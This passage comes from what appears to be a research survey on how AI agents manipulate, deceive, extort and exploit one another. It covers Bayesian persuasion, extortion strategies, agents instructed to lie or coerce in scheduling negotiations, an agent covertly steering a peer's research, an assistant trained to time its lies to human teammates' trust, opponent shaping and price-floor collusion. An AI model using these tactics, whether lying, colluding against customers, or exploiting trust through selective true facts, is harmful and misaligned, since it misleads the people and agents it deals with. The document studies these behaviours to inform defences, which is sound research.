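Unequal payoffs alone are also a poor sign of wrongdoing. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* explains that repeating a game like the prisoner's dilemma for long enough creates new equilibria, most of which give one player a higher payoff than the other.

The threat does not separate tit-for-tat from extortion either, because a target that always defects ends up with 1 point per round against both. They differ in how much of the joint gain from cooperating the target can keep, which is half against tit-for-tat and only a quarter against extortion. The ability to control the other player's score also fails to distinguish coordination from manipulation. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that, in laboratory games between people and computer players, generous and extortionate strategies both enforced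 a relationship between the players' scores.

A baseline is easier to find for a lie than for a threat, because the natural comparison is the same negotiation without the false statement. With a threat, we would still have to work out what the other side would do instead. Suppose the seller's costs are 60, the item is worth 100 to the buyer, and honest bargaining would lead to a price of 80. The buyer's agent invents a rival quote of 66, and the seller accepts 65. The seller gains 5, which is more than the 0 it would get from no sale but less than the 20 it would get from an honest one, the same pattern as with extortion.

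Some behaviour fails against all of these baselines. For example, Lu and colleagues' far-sighted shaper left naive learners with less than they could have secured by defecting in every round.

A conflict of interest can also be hard to notice when the target benefits. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that nudges a person to stand up. The nudge may be helpful if the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if the agent's main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour, even if standing up benefits the person equally in both cases.

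### Are outsiders worse off?

The price floor passes every test limited to the agents involved. Suppose each item costs both sellers 60 and customers value it at 100. Competition would push the price down to just above 60, but the sellers' agents agree not to sell below 80. Neither agent deceives or threatens the other, both understand the arrangement, and both gain, but each customer's gain falls from almost 40 to 20.

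This agreement is cooperation under the definitions in *Fig* (2026), a study of how agents behave towards each other in games, because the agents coordinate to reach a mutually beneficial outcome. It is also covert coordination if they hide it from other players or an overseer. Secrecy makes the agreement harder to stop, but the customers lose money either way, since they would pay 80 even if the sellers announced the floor in public.

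A second economic test is therefore whether anyone outside the interaction is worse off. On its own, this test is far too broad. Two agents that learn to divide a Harvest field efficiently may leave fewer apples for a third, and a firm that improves its product takes customers from its rivals. Most people accept such losses, so the test also needs some account of what outsiders are entitled to.

The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. This explanation fits the price floor well, whether or not it holds for manipulation in general. Competition law gives customers a claim to prices that sellers set independently. The agreement violates that claim, but nobody interferes with either seller's decision, so "collusion" is a clearer term for the price floor than "manipulation".

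### The six cases compared

In the table, the target is the agent whose behaviour the influencer changes. For the price floor, the target is the other seller. The table also uses the target's welfare as a proxy for Carroll and colleagues' concept of harm.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Hidden from the target? | Philosophical category | Process (Smith and colleagues) | Is the target better off? | Are outsiders worse off? |
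|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements that reveal food | Yes, if trained on influence | Possible | The signal is open, the bonus is not | Neither trickery nor pressure | Persuasion, if deliberate | Yes | Not usually |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | If learned for its effect | No | Mild pressure | Coercion, if deliberate | Yes, compared with mutual defection | No |
| Extortion | Yes | If learned for its effect | Moves are open, the terms are hard to see | Pressure | Coercion, if deliberate | More than mutual defection, less than mutual cooperation | No |
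| Invented quote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trickery | Deception | More than no sale, less than an honest sale | Not usually |
| Price floor | Yes | Yes | No | Neither trickery nor pressure | Persuasion, at most | Yes | Yes, customers |
| Steering research | Yes | Yes | The arguments are open, the goal is not | Trickery, on some accounts | Persuasion, if the claims are true | No, if its task is good research | Yes, those who need the research |

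No single column separates the acceptable cases from the others. Tit-for-tat and extortion differ clearly only in what the target gets, and only when the baseline is fair cooperation. Without the column for outsiders, the price floor looks as harmless as the agent that reveals food. Steering research looks like ordinary persuasion unless one considers what the influencer is hiding and who needs the results.

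### Where researchers agree and disagree

All of these approaches allow an agent to give another agent true and relevant information for a purpose it does not hide. They broadly agree that deceiving a target to gain an advantage is unacceptable, and most treat deception as a form of manipulation, but their definitions differ in detail. *Fig* counts something as deception only if an agent sustains a false belief over several turns or interactions, so a single invented quote that closes the deal at once would not qualify.

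Researchers disagree most about whether open pressure is manipulation. Carroll and colleagues say it is not, while many philosophers count guilt trips and nagging as standard examples. Researchers also disagree about whether a manipulator needs intentions. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it hurts the target, but the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where significant harm results or is likely, because a law must define what it prohibits. Researchers have not settled whether using true arguments to serve a hidden goal is manipulation. This question may matter more for AI agents than the other disputes, because an agent could redirect others this way without failing a test for lies or threats.

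The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, people should identify the specific feature that makes an influence look manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. Current evaluations show why this would help. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for detecting collusion among AI agents, includes a scale from 0 to 5 for agents' attempts to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. Mild persuasion without deception scores 2 and an explicit strategy of deception scores 5, so the scale counts honest argument as a milder form of lying.

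*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) defines manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine informed decisions. The authors judge only what models produce and make no claim about intent. In one of their games, six agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pool, which the program multiplies and divides equally. The main measure of manipulation is the share of tokens the tested model keeps. A model that openly announced it would contribute nothing, and then did so, would get the highest possible score without misinforming anyone.

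Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how much they manipulated in this game and in four other tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055. Models that withheld more tokens in this game tended to rank lower in a debate task, which measured how far a model shifted a jury towards a false claim. Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. They may be right, but withholding tokens and misleading a jury are different behaviours, and the correlation may be low partly because the study counts both as manipulation.

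## Whether the freedom to ignore a message protects the target

Jaques and colleagues argue that a message can influence a target only if it contains something useful, because the target is free to ignore it. If they are right, disputes over how to define manipulation matter much less when agents influence each other by talking, because the target would gain from listening whatever the sender's motive. Economic theory supports the weaker claim that a target that reasons perfectly won't lose by listening, on average, though it may not gain either.

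### A rational judge and a biased prosecutor

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked how far a sender can steer a receiver who reasons perfectly and knows what the sender wants. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

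With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 per cent of the time. With a perfect investigation, she would convict the guilty 30 per cent and always be right. The prosecutor does better by choosing a vaguer investigation, which incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
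| Investigation points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convict |
| Investigation points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquit |

After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

$$\frac{30}{30+30} = 0.5,$$

which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. That makes 70 correct verdicts, the same number as if she had ignored the evidence.

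The judge's freedom to ignore the evidence guarantees only that she is no worse off with it. All the benefit of the investigation goes to the prosecutor. Without the evidence, the judge's 30 mistakes are letting guilty people go free, and with it they are sending innocent people to prison. She considers these mistakes equally bad, but the defendants don't, so influence that leaves the target no worse off can still seriously harm outsiders.

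This result depends on the strong assumption that the prosecutor can commit. He chooses the investigation in advance, the judge knows which one he chose, and the prosecutor must report the outcome honestly. If he could say whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would learn nothing and acquit them all. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can't commit never gains more than one who can, so no kind of communication could get this judge to convict more than 60 per cent of defendants.

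They also show that the outcome stays the same if the prosecutor may withhold results, as long as the judge can verify what he reports. Fact-checking would therefore not help her, because everything she hears is already true. The prosecutor gains by choosing what to investigate.

The judge could do better if she could also commit. Suppose she bound herself to convict only when guilt is at least 90 per cent likely. The prosecutor's best investigation would then incriminate the 30 guilty defendants and only 3.3 of the innocent ones, and 96.7 per cent of her verdicts would be right. But she must be willing to acquit a defendant who is 60 per cent likely to be guilty, even though a conviction would more likely be correct in that case. Press and Dyson's more perceptive target faces the same choice when deciding whether to turn down a bad deal in the hope of a better one.

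### What the argument needs

The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor gathers evidence. An agent that deals with a stranger has to learn from experience whether listening pays, and this protects it only under certain conditions:

- The two agents meet repeatedly, so that the target can use what it learns about the sender.
- The target can check the sender's claims, or can at least find out later whether acting on them paid off.
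- The target learns faster than the liar adapts.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. In the two-route example, suppose the target follows a sender's advice as long as at least half of that sender's past advice was right. A sender that tells the truth 500 times can then lie about 500 times before the target stops listening. By then the target has taken the faster route about half the time, as it would have by guessing. But if the sender saved its lies for the trips that mattered most, the target has lost a great deal.

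A target that judges the sender by only the last 20 messages would stop following its advice after about ten lies in a row. The sender could avoid this by lying slightly less than half the time, and the target would keep following advice that is barely better than a guess. This is close to the prosecutor's solution, in which half of the incriminating results are wrong.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, worked out how much a sender can gain from a receiver that learns over many rounds. Their sender makes no commitments and can change its strategy at any time. How much it can gain depends on how well the receiver learns. They measure this by regret, which is how much better the receiver could have done in hindsight with a different way of responding.

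Many learning methods ensure that a receiver does almost as well over the whole period as it would have with the best fixed rule for answering messages. Against such a receiver, a sender can do almost as well as if it could commit in advance, by using the same strategy in every round. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor would win convictions in close to 60 per cent of cases without any legal duty to be honest. The judge learns from repeated contact how much the prosecutor's evidence is worth, but this also makes the evidence credible enough for the prosecutor to exploit.

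A receiver meets a stricter standard if, over all the times it answered a given message with a given action, switching to a different action would not have given it a better result. Lin and Chen prove that if the receiver meets this standard and has no private information, the sender can gain hardly more than it could with commitment, even if it knows exactly how the receiver learns.

Many common learning methods do not meet the stricter standard, because they favour whichever action has the best total record so far. Lin and Chen give an example in which a sender exploits such a receiver by being truthful for the first half of the game and then swapping the meanings of its two messages. The receiver keeps responding to the old meanings because doing so worked well for so long. The sender averages about half a point per round, whereas it would get nothing from a receiver that reasoned perfectly.

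### Scheduling and shared research

In a November 2026 study, Smith and colleagues tested how language-model agents influence each other. They instructed an influencer to change a target's decision through persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without that instruction. The experiments therefore measure what models can do when told to, and give little evidence of what they would do on their own.

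In one setting, two assistants arrange a one-hour meeting for two team leads of equal rank. Each assistant sees only its own team lead's calendar. Of the eight possible slots, exactly one is free for both team leads, and each side's preferred slot clashes with something in the other's calendar. The influencer scores 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for another slot free on its side, and 0 for a slot that clashes or for no meeting. Each row of the table covers about 2,000 runs or more.

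| Influencer's instructions | Gets its preferred slot | Settles for another free slot | No meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Deception was the only approach that clearly raised the influencer's average score. With persuasion, the influencer got the preferred slot far more often than with fair negotiation, but so many talks failed that its average score didn't improve. The coercion runs are not strictly comparable, because they had a lower limit on messages and the influencer could not compromise.

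Targets varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.4 mini gave in to persuasion in 62 per cent of runs and Gemma 4 31B in 47 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 1 per cent. Claude offered the slot that suited both sides in 94 per cent of the persuasion runs, but the influencer usually refused, and 62 per cent of these negotiations ended with no meeting. Claude used its freedom to ignore the messages, yet it often lost a meeting that both team leads wanted, because a target still needs the sender's agreement.

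When the influencer was free to lie, Claude gave up the slot in 53 per cent of runs, and the other two targets did so in more than 80 per cent. The game leaves the target unprotected because the two assistants negotiate only once and neither can check what the other says about its calendar. Believing such claims may be sensible if most assistants are honest, but then an occasional liar benefits from the others' honesty.

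In the other peer setting, two agents did AI research side by side. Both studied how a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's flawed labels, but they started from different ideas. The influencer's hidden goal was to get the target to drop its own line of work and adopt another. The influencer could not message the target privately or punish it, so it had to rely on its research results and its posts on a shared forum. Its instructions ruled out fabrication, and Smith and colleagues report that it rarely made anything up.

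When one agent tried to persuade the other to change direction, the target did so 21 percentage points more often than in the baseline, where both agents just did their research. The increase was more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to redirect a copy of itself, but several other influencers had little or no measurable effect. Of the 23 pairings, 12 showed a significant increase and none showed a significant decrease.

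A change of direction isn't necessarily harmful, since researchers should sometimes follow a colleague's better idea. A language model also judged whether the change had occurred, and it could have been wrong. But the experiment still challenges Jaques and colleagues' argument because more of the conditions the argument relies on were present. The agents worked in turns over 16 sessions, and the target could check posts against shared files and run its own evaluations. True statements were still enough to redirect it, much as true evidence was enough for the prosecutor.

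More contact may even have helped the influencer. In a small pilot with one pair of models and a more detailed prompt, the target changed direction in 20 per cent of runs with 8 sessions and 64 per cent of runs with 16, though the first figure is a rough estimate from only 15 runs. More contact protects a target only if the target uses it to learn about the sender's motives.

In three further settings, where the target had to approve or reject the influencer's proposals, deception again had the largest effect.

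### Liars and lone experts

Anthropic published two tests of listeners in August 2026. In the first, a model makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. It depends on reports from four scouts, each of which describes part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the model that a scout might lie. Because the reports overlap, the liar eventually contradicts the others.

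In this test, the listener deals with the scouts repeatedly and can check their claims, and the scripted liar never adapts. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85 per cent of the time, but the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Newer models generally came closer to performing as well as a listener that excludes a scout once two others have contradicted it. So models can learn to disregard a liar under favourable conditions, though many do it poorly.

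In the second test, four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all know favour the worse option. Individual members hold other facts that should decide the matter, so they have to share them and the rest have to believe them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

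Most of these groups did worse than a coin toss, which would have given 50 per cent. No member had a reason to lie or a conflicting interest. Discussion can mislead a group simply because some true facts get much more attention than others, and the freedom to ignore messages makes this worse if members ignore the important one.

A general rise in suspicion can't cure both failures, because in each test one voice contradicts the rest. Suppose the common facts make option X four times as likely to be better as option Y, and one member reports a fact in favour of Y. An honest member would always have this fact to report if Y is better, but only one time in 16 if X is better. A liar would report it either way. If *h* is the probability that the speaker is honest, the others should switch to Y when

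$$\frac{1}{h/16 + (1-h)} > 4, \qquad\text{that is, when } h > 0.8.$$

A listener that gives every speaker a 90 per cent chance of being honest will believe a lone expert, but also a lone liar. If it lowers that chance to 60 per cent, it will ignore both. No single level of trust works for both speakers, so the listener needs a way to tell who is speaking, what they have said before and what they stand to gain.

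### An assistant that learned when to lie

A liar that adapts is harder to deal with than a scripted scout. In *Learning to Lie*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) trained an AI assistant to work out when its teammates would believe it. The targets were people, but the experiment is a useful test of whether a target can learn fast enough to protect itself.

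Twenty-five teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with the assistant. In each round, everyone gave an answer, and after a discussion each student divided influence points among the three students and the assistant. The team scored the points given to those with the right answer, so knowing whom to trust raised the score. The students then saw the correct answer. Repeated contact and immediate feedback gave them as good a chance to learn this as they could expect.

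For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time. In each of the other 15, it chose whether to answer correctly, aiming to do the team as much damage as possible. It based each choice on a model of how the students' trust would respond. A lie could lose the team points immediately, but it would also make the next lie less effective.

Musaffar and colleagues tried two such models: a simple formula from psychology that counts the successes and failures a person has seen, and a small neural network trained on data from the game. The drop in team scores was statistically significant when the assistant used the network, but not when it used the formula (*p* = 0.12). Teams gave the assistant's answers less and less weight once it had started lying, but by then it had already done much of the harm to their scores.

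Any assistant that began making more mistakes would have caused some of this damage. The difference between the two versions is better evidence that managing trust matters, because the version that predicted trust more accurately did more harm. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the versions also differed in what they optimised and how far ahead they planned.

Language models were no safer than people. Musaffar and colleagues gave four models the records of the human games, including the chat, and asked them to distribute the points. The lies harmed all four. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most, partly because they had done best before the attack and so had more to lose. These models are now old, and the recorded assistant was responding to students, so it could not exploit what the models themselves tended to trust.

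### Reputation, verification and identity

Defenders of the original argument can reply that these experiments leave out the institutions that protect people from liars. As Anthropic points out, human societies do not rely on everyone being a good judge of truth. People who lie lose their reputation, courts discount the testimony of interested parties, and reviewers check an author's claims. Agents have few such institutions yet. If agents had lasting identities, records of past conduct and practical ways to check claims, liars would risk more, and their targets would have more evidence for judging what they are told.

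Agents form reputations when they can remember. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five language-model agents play repeated games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Agents that remembered earlier games referred to each other's past conduct, and players with a good reputation joined teams 46 per cent more often. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), the game itself provides the memory by showing each agent how well its neighbours' past declarations matched their actions.

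A good record also helps a dishonest agent, because its partners check it less. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that more capable models checked a proven partner roughly 60 to 85 per cent less than the same models did without memory. Suppose an agent that used to check everything now checks a random 15 per cent of its partner's work. If the partner starts lying, the agent will catch it on the seventh lie, on average. If the agent still checks 40 per cent, it will take two or three lies.

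Trust recovered more slowly than it had formed, which punishes a liar once the target has caught it. But agents that kept checking everything spent more and were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), which proposes a method for judging peers by their track record, warns that agents may rely too much on a peer that was once reliable but has since failed or come under an attacker's control.

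As the courtroom example suggests, a reputation for honesty protects a target much better against lies than against the selective use of true facts. A sender known for never lying can use its credibility to present only the facts that serve its purpose. Kamenica and Gentzkow list reputation among the ways a sender can commit to a policy on what information to gather.

To verify messages well, an agent has to know when a check is worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on this in 324 scenarios, each with three successive decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The scenarios give all the probabilities and costs, so the best choice can be calculated exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 96.9 per cent of scenarios, and the other six models did so in between 56.5 and 81.5 per cent.

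Most of the models bought too many tests. In 32 scenarios, a certain kind of test was not worth buying, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought it in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, a test that cost 0.30 reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Often the result could not have changed the decision. Models also skipped some tests that were worth buying.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result is encouraging because it shows that a model can manage its trust almost perfectly when it knows the odds. But the partners in Chu and Huang's study mostly fail at rates that the rules specify and don't try to outwit the listener. An agent facing a clever liar doesn't know the odds, and the liar can change them.

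Verification works best against the kind of lie told in the scheduling game. If the target's assistant could ask a trusted service whether a slot was really taken, without seeing the rest of the calendar, lying would lose most of its advantage. Verification would help the redirected researcher less, because that agent needed to know which findings its colleague had left out and why the colleague was presenting the others. Rules about disclosing goals, or a third agent with a different interest, would help the researcher more.

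Both remedies require agents to have stable identities. A company can easily copy an agent, rename it or give it a new purpose, so an agent known for lying can return under a new name. Treating every newcomer with suspicion would reduce the benefit of a new name but would also shut out honest newcomers, much as a sceptical group dismisses the lone expert.

Giving senders lasting identities doesn't protect a target that responds to the words regardless of who says them. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) measures how often models abandon a correct answer when the prompt asserts a wrong one. Some conditions attribute the wrong answer to named people or experts, and another attributes it to no one. Most of the effect remains without a speaker. A model with this weakness would need to learn to keep a well-founded answer before records of who is reliable could help it much.

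### An experiment that could settle the question

A longer version of the scheduling game would test the argument. The same two assistants would arrange a hundred meetings, some much more important than others. Researchers would reward the influencer for its own results, without telling it to deceive, and let the target learn from its own results too. They would vary how fast each side learns, whether the target can check calendars afterwards, and whether the influencer can come back under a new name.

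Experiments should compare the target's results with those of two others: one that receives proposals but no other messages, and one whose partner is always honest. If Jaques and colleagues are right, a target with time to learn will do at least as well as the one that receives only proposals. The prosecutor example suggests that it could do that well and still get almost none of the benefit an honest partner would have given it. If the target did much worse than the one that receives only proposals whenever the influencer learned faster than it did, the freedom to ignore messages would do little to protect people whose agents are weaker than the ones they deal with.

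## Whether exploitation lasts when the other side can respond

Besides ignoring what it hears, a target can change how it plays, withhold cooperation or put pressure on the influencer in return. Weis and colleagues argued that this pressure leads agents able to extort each other to cooperate, but their agents were equals in a game with two players and two moves. Experiments with less equal agents suggest that exploitation shrinks when both sides plan for each other's learning, though cooperation does not always replace it. Against a target that only adapts to recent play, exploitation can persist even if the target learns quickly and knows a lot about its opponent.

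### One language model shapes another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could steer another's learning. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b, a small model with about 2 billion parameters, and each answered with a single letter per round. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 points and the other got nothing.

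ShapeLLM trains one agent, the shaper, in trials of five episodes with 20 rounds each. The target is a naive learner that observes the previous round's moves and updates after every episode. The shaper also observes a running count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial. It updates only at the end of the trial, after the target has changed several times, and it learns from its total reward over all five episodes. It can therefore discover that cooperating early changes the target in ways that increase the shaper's later reward.

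After training, each pair played 100 games. In pairs of naive learners, both players defected throughout and each earned 1.00 per round. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the naive learner 0.10. These scores imply that the naive learner cooperated almost always while the shaper defected in about 97 per cent of rounds.

This is worse for the target than extortion. A player using one of Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies could earn at most 3⅔ points in this game, because it has to leave the target slightly more than the 1 point each player gets from mutual defection. The shaper earned more than that because its target was not playing a best reply. The target could have earned at least ten times as much by always defecting.

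The shaper's strategy developed in three phases during training. In the first, it cooperated often and then sharply cut its cooperation. In the second, it cooperated at a steady level, which kept the target cooperating. In the third, it slowly cooperated less until it was taking nearly everything. Targets that were more cooperative at the start did slightly worse, because the shaper could stop rewarding them sooner.

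One likely reason the target didn't learn to escape exploitation is that it almost never defected, so it rarely saw that defecting would increase its reward. The scores come from games played after training, so they don't show whether the target would eventually recover against a shaper that had stopped changing.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. Both players still ended up with 1.00, so the extra information was not enough to win. But this count reset every episode, while the shaper's lasted for the whole trial, so the test doesn't separate the effect of longer memory from the effect of later updates.

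The shaper also beat its target in two other games. In Chicken it earned 2.98 to its target's 1.01. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, it earned 0.99 and its target lost 0.99. A target that chose heads or tails at random would have broken even.

### Reward design

The same method helped both players when cooperation suited the shaper. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 points each if they pursue a stag together. If only one pursues the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 3 for going after a hare. If both go for hares, each gets 1. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, and the average across all pairs was 1.30 points per player. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. The shaper had no reason to exploit its target, because catching the stag together gave it the highest possible score.

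In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's reward to get this effect. They raised its payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the target's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then earned 5.88 and the target 2.86, which is close to full cooperation. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs.

| Shaper's reward when | Both cooperate | Only the shaper cooperates | Only the target cooperates | Both defect |
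|---|---|---|---|---|
| It gets its own payoff | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| It gets a bonus for mutual cooperation | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| It gets the sum of both payoffs | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Paying the shaper the sum left it open to exploitation. As the bottom row shows, a shaper paid this way does better in each round by cooperating, whatever the target does. The target can then defect and collect 4 points per round while the shaper's own payoff is zero. With the bonus, the shaper prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its target, but it still loses by cooperating with a defector, so it has a reason to refuse.

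A shaper rewarded with the sum still has some reason to resist. It gives up 2 points in each round in which it answers defection with defection, and gains 2 points in each later round of mutual cooperation that this produces. Punishment would therefore be worthwhile if the cooperation it produced lasted longer than the punishment. But this is hard to discover when an easier policy already earns the agent 4 points per round.

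A bonus for mutual cooperation requires the designer to know which outcome counts as cooperation, which is easy in a game with two moves and much harder in a negotiation. The bonus could also reward collusion, for example if two sellers' agents received it for keeping prices high together.

Another approach leaves an agent's reward selfish but changes how it learns from that reward. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* does this with Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent more willing to help a partner after things have gone well. The trained agents cooperated but punished greedy partners. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a naive learner against it, the learner moved towards cooperation instead of learning to exploit it. So a target that already has a policy of withdrawing cooperation can resist exploitation without learning during the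 encounter. Once trained, the agent no longer needs to know how well its partner is doing.

### Speed and foresight

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that learning faster does not let a target escape exploitation. Its system, DUOS, learns a rule for updating its own policy after each match. The rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and its record of the match, including the other player's moves. It has no access to the opponent's policy, payoffs or way of learning.

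In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS averaged 3.96 against a naive learner, which averaged 0.90. The naive learner took larger learning steps than DUOS had encountered in training, and it received DUOS's exact policy after every match. But it treated that policy as fixed, so it kept adapting to a policy that was about to change. By the end of 50 matches, it was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent.

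Lee and colleagues then repeated the encounter with DUOS's policy fixed at its final version from the first match onward. The naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds by the end, and DUOS's average fell to 1.42. So the exploitation depended on DUOS changing its policy during the encounter. This suggests that one possible defence is to make an agent's partners commit to a policy for some time, though a partner could still commit to an extortionate one.

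Lee and colleagues also matched several shapers against each other. M-FOS is Lu and colleagues' far-sighted shaper, and SHAPER is a simpler successor. The table gives average points per round in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| DUOS and M-FOS | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| DUOS and a version of LOLA | 2.58 | 2.76 |
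| DUOS and another DUOS agent | 2.93 | 2.93 |

The gap between different shapers was at most 0.27 points, compared with more than 3 when DUOS played the naive learner, so mutual pressure did limit exploitation. But it was not enough to make M-FOS and SHAPER cooperate. They ended up closer to mutual defection, which is worth 1 point, than to mutual cooperation, which is worth 3.

The cooperation between DUOS agents is weaker evidence that mutual pressure curbs exploitation than the cooperation between Weis and colleagues' agents. In two-fifths of the lifetimes in its initial training, DUOS played against a copy of itself, and Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the average of their two payoffs. This gave the agents a shared interest that two strangers would lack.

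In the game of Chicken, an exploited agent can score higher by giving way, which lets the exploitation last. In Lee and colleagues' version, two drivers who both swerve get 3 points each, and a crash gives both nothing. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. M-FOS had learned to go straight. A DUOS rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma usually went straight too, and the resulting crashes left it with 0.11 points per round and M-FOS with 0.30. A rule trained on Chicken mostly swerved, which raised its own score to 0.98 and M-FOS's to 3.87.

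Giving way was the better choice for DUOS in that encounter, and it let M-FOS keep going straight. A target might still refuse to give way in order to build a reputation or make the shaper change course, but that works only if the shaper is still learning and the target can withstand the crashes.

Training an agent against opponents that specialise in exploitation makes it harder to exploit in some games. Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained an exploiter against DUOS, added it to the pool of opponents and trained DUOS further. In matching pennies, this reduced a new exploiter's possible gain from 0.376 to 0.144 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, a difference that could be due to chance.

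The results were less clear in the Coin Game, where DUOS's rule turned into ordinary reinforcement learning and did no shaping. SHAPER still earned 0.534 points per step against a naive learner, which lost 0.754. Against M-FOS, a weaker shaper, SHAPER earned only 0.032, but M-FOS still lost 0.298, so removing the gain from exploitation does not always remove the harm.

### Knowing what others believe

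An agent that understands its targets' beliefs can also gain an advantage by influencing them. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) train agents to influence what others infer about their hidden roles. Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be a spy or loyal, and the player makes a move that a loyal player makes 60 per cent of the time and a spy 30 per cent. The observer should then lower its estimate of the chance that the player is a spy to one third, and after three such moves to one ninth.

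Sane and colleagues' method, D-BOS, calculates how these beliefs will develop over the next few moves and favours moves that lead to beliefs that benefit the agent. It contains no instruction to deceive. The agent conceals its role when it gains by looking trustworthy to enemies and reveals its role when it gains by being recognised by allies.

The method was tested in a five-player version of Avalon with two spies. Agents trained in the ordinary way won 34.3 per cent of games. Agents with a fixed bonus for hiding their role won only 24.3 per cent, while D-BOS agents that looked three moves ahead won 42.3 per cent. Agents that looked only one move ahead but modelled each observer's view separately did best, winning 55.7 per cent. Modelling observers separately seems to have helped more than planning further ahead, although the results varied a lot between runs.

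The advantage depends on accurate knowledge. Sane and colleagues prove that the worst-case error in predicting an observer's beliefs grows with each step of lookahead. In a more complex visual game, agents that looked three steps ahead had a win rate of 20.5 per cent, but those that looked five steps ahead had a win rate of 6.6 per cent, below the 10.1 per cent from ordinary training. In a version of the Coin Game where roles changed often, the gain was small because the agents had little time to form beliefs worth shaping.

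Exploitation may therefore be harder against unfamiliar partners and in short relationships. But the observers in these experiments trained alongside the shaper, and all the agents shared one network that took their role as an input. This let the shaper calculate how a spy or a loyal player would probably act in its place, which would be harder with a stranger's agent. Sane and colleagues have not tested the shaper against opponents it did not train with.

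### Paying and fining each other

Agents that can reward or penalise one another can answer exploitation directly, but this works only if the other side responds. *PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that learn to send each other such incentives. In the main task, a robot earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but one or more others must first operate a lever, losing 1 point each. The robots that leave can use incentives to compensate those that stay.

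Li and colleagues made one robot send incentives as usual but ignore those it received. It consistently earned more than the others because it could influence them without being influenced in return. The group also learned the task faster. With two robots, learning took about 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000. Li and colleagues think the others could adapt more easily to a partner that didn't keep changing its behaviour in response to theirs.

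So one-sided influence can raise a group's total reward while making the split less equal. The group did not gain in this way in the prisoner's dilemma, because the unresponsive agent could maximise its own reward without producing the best joint result.

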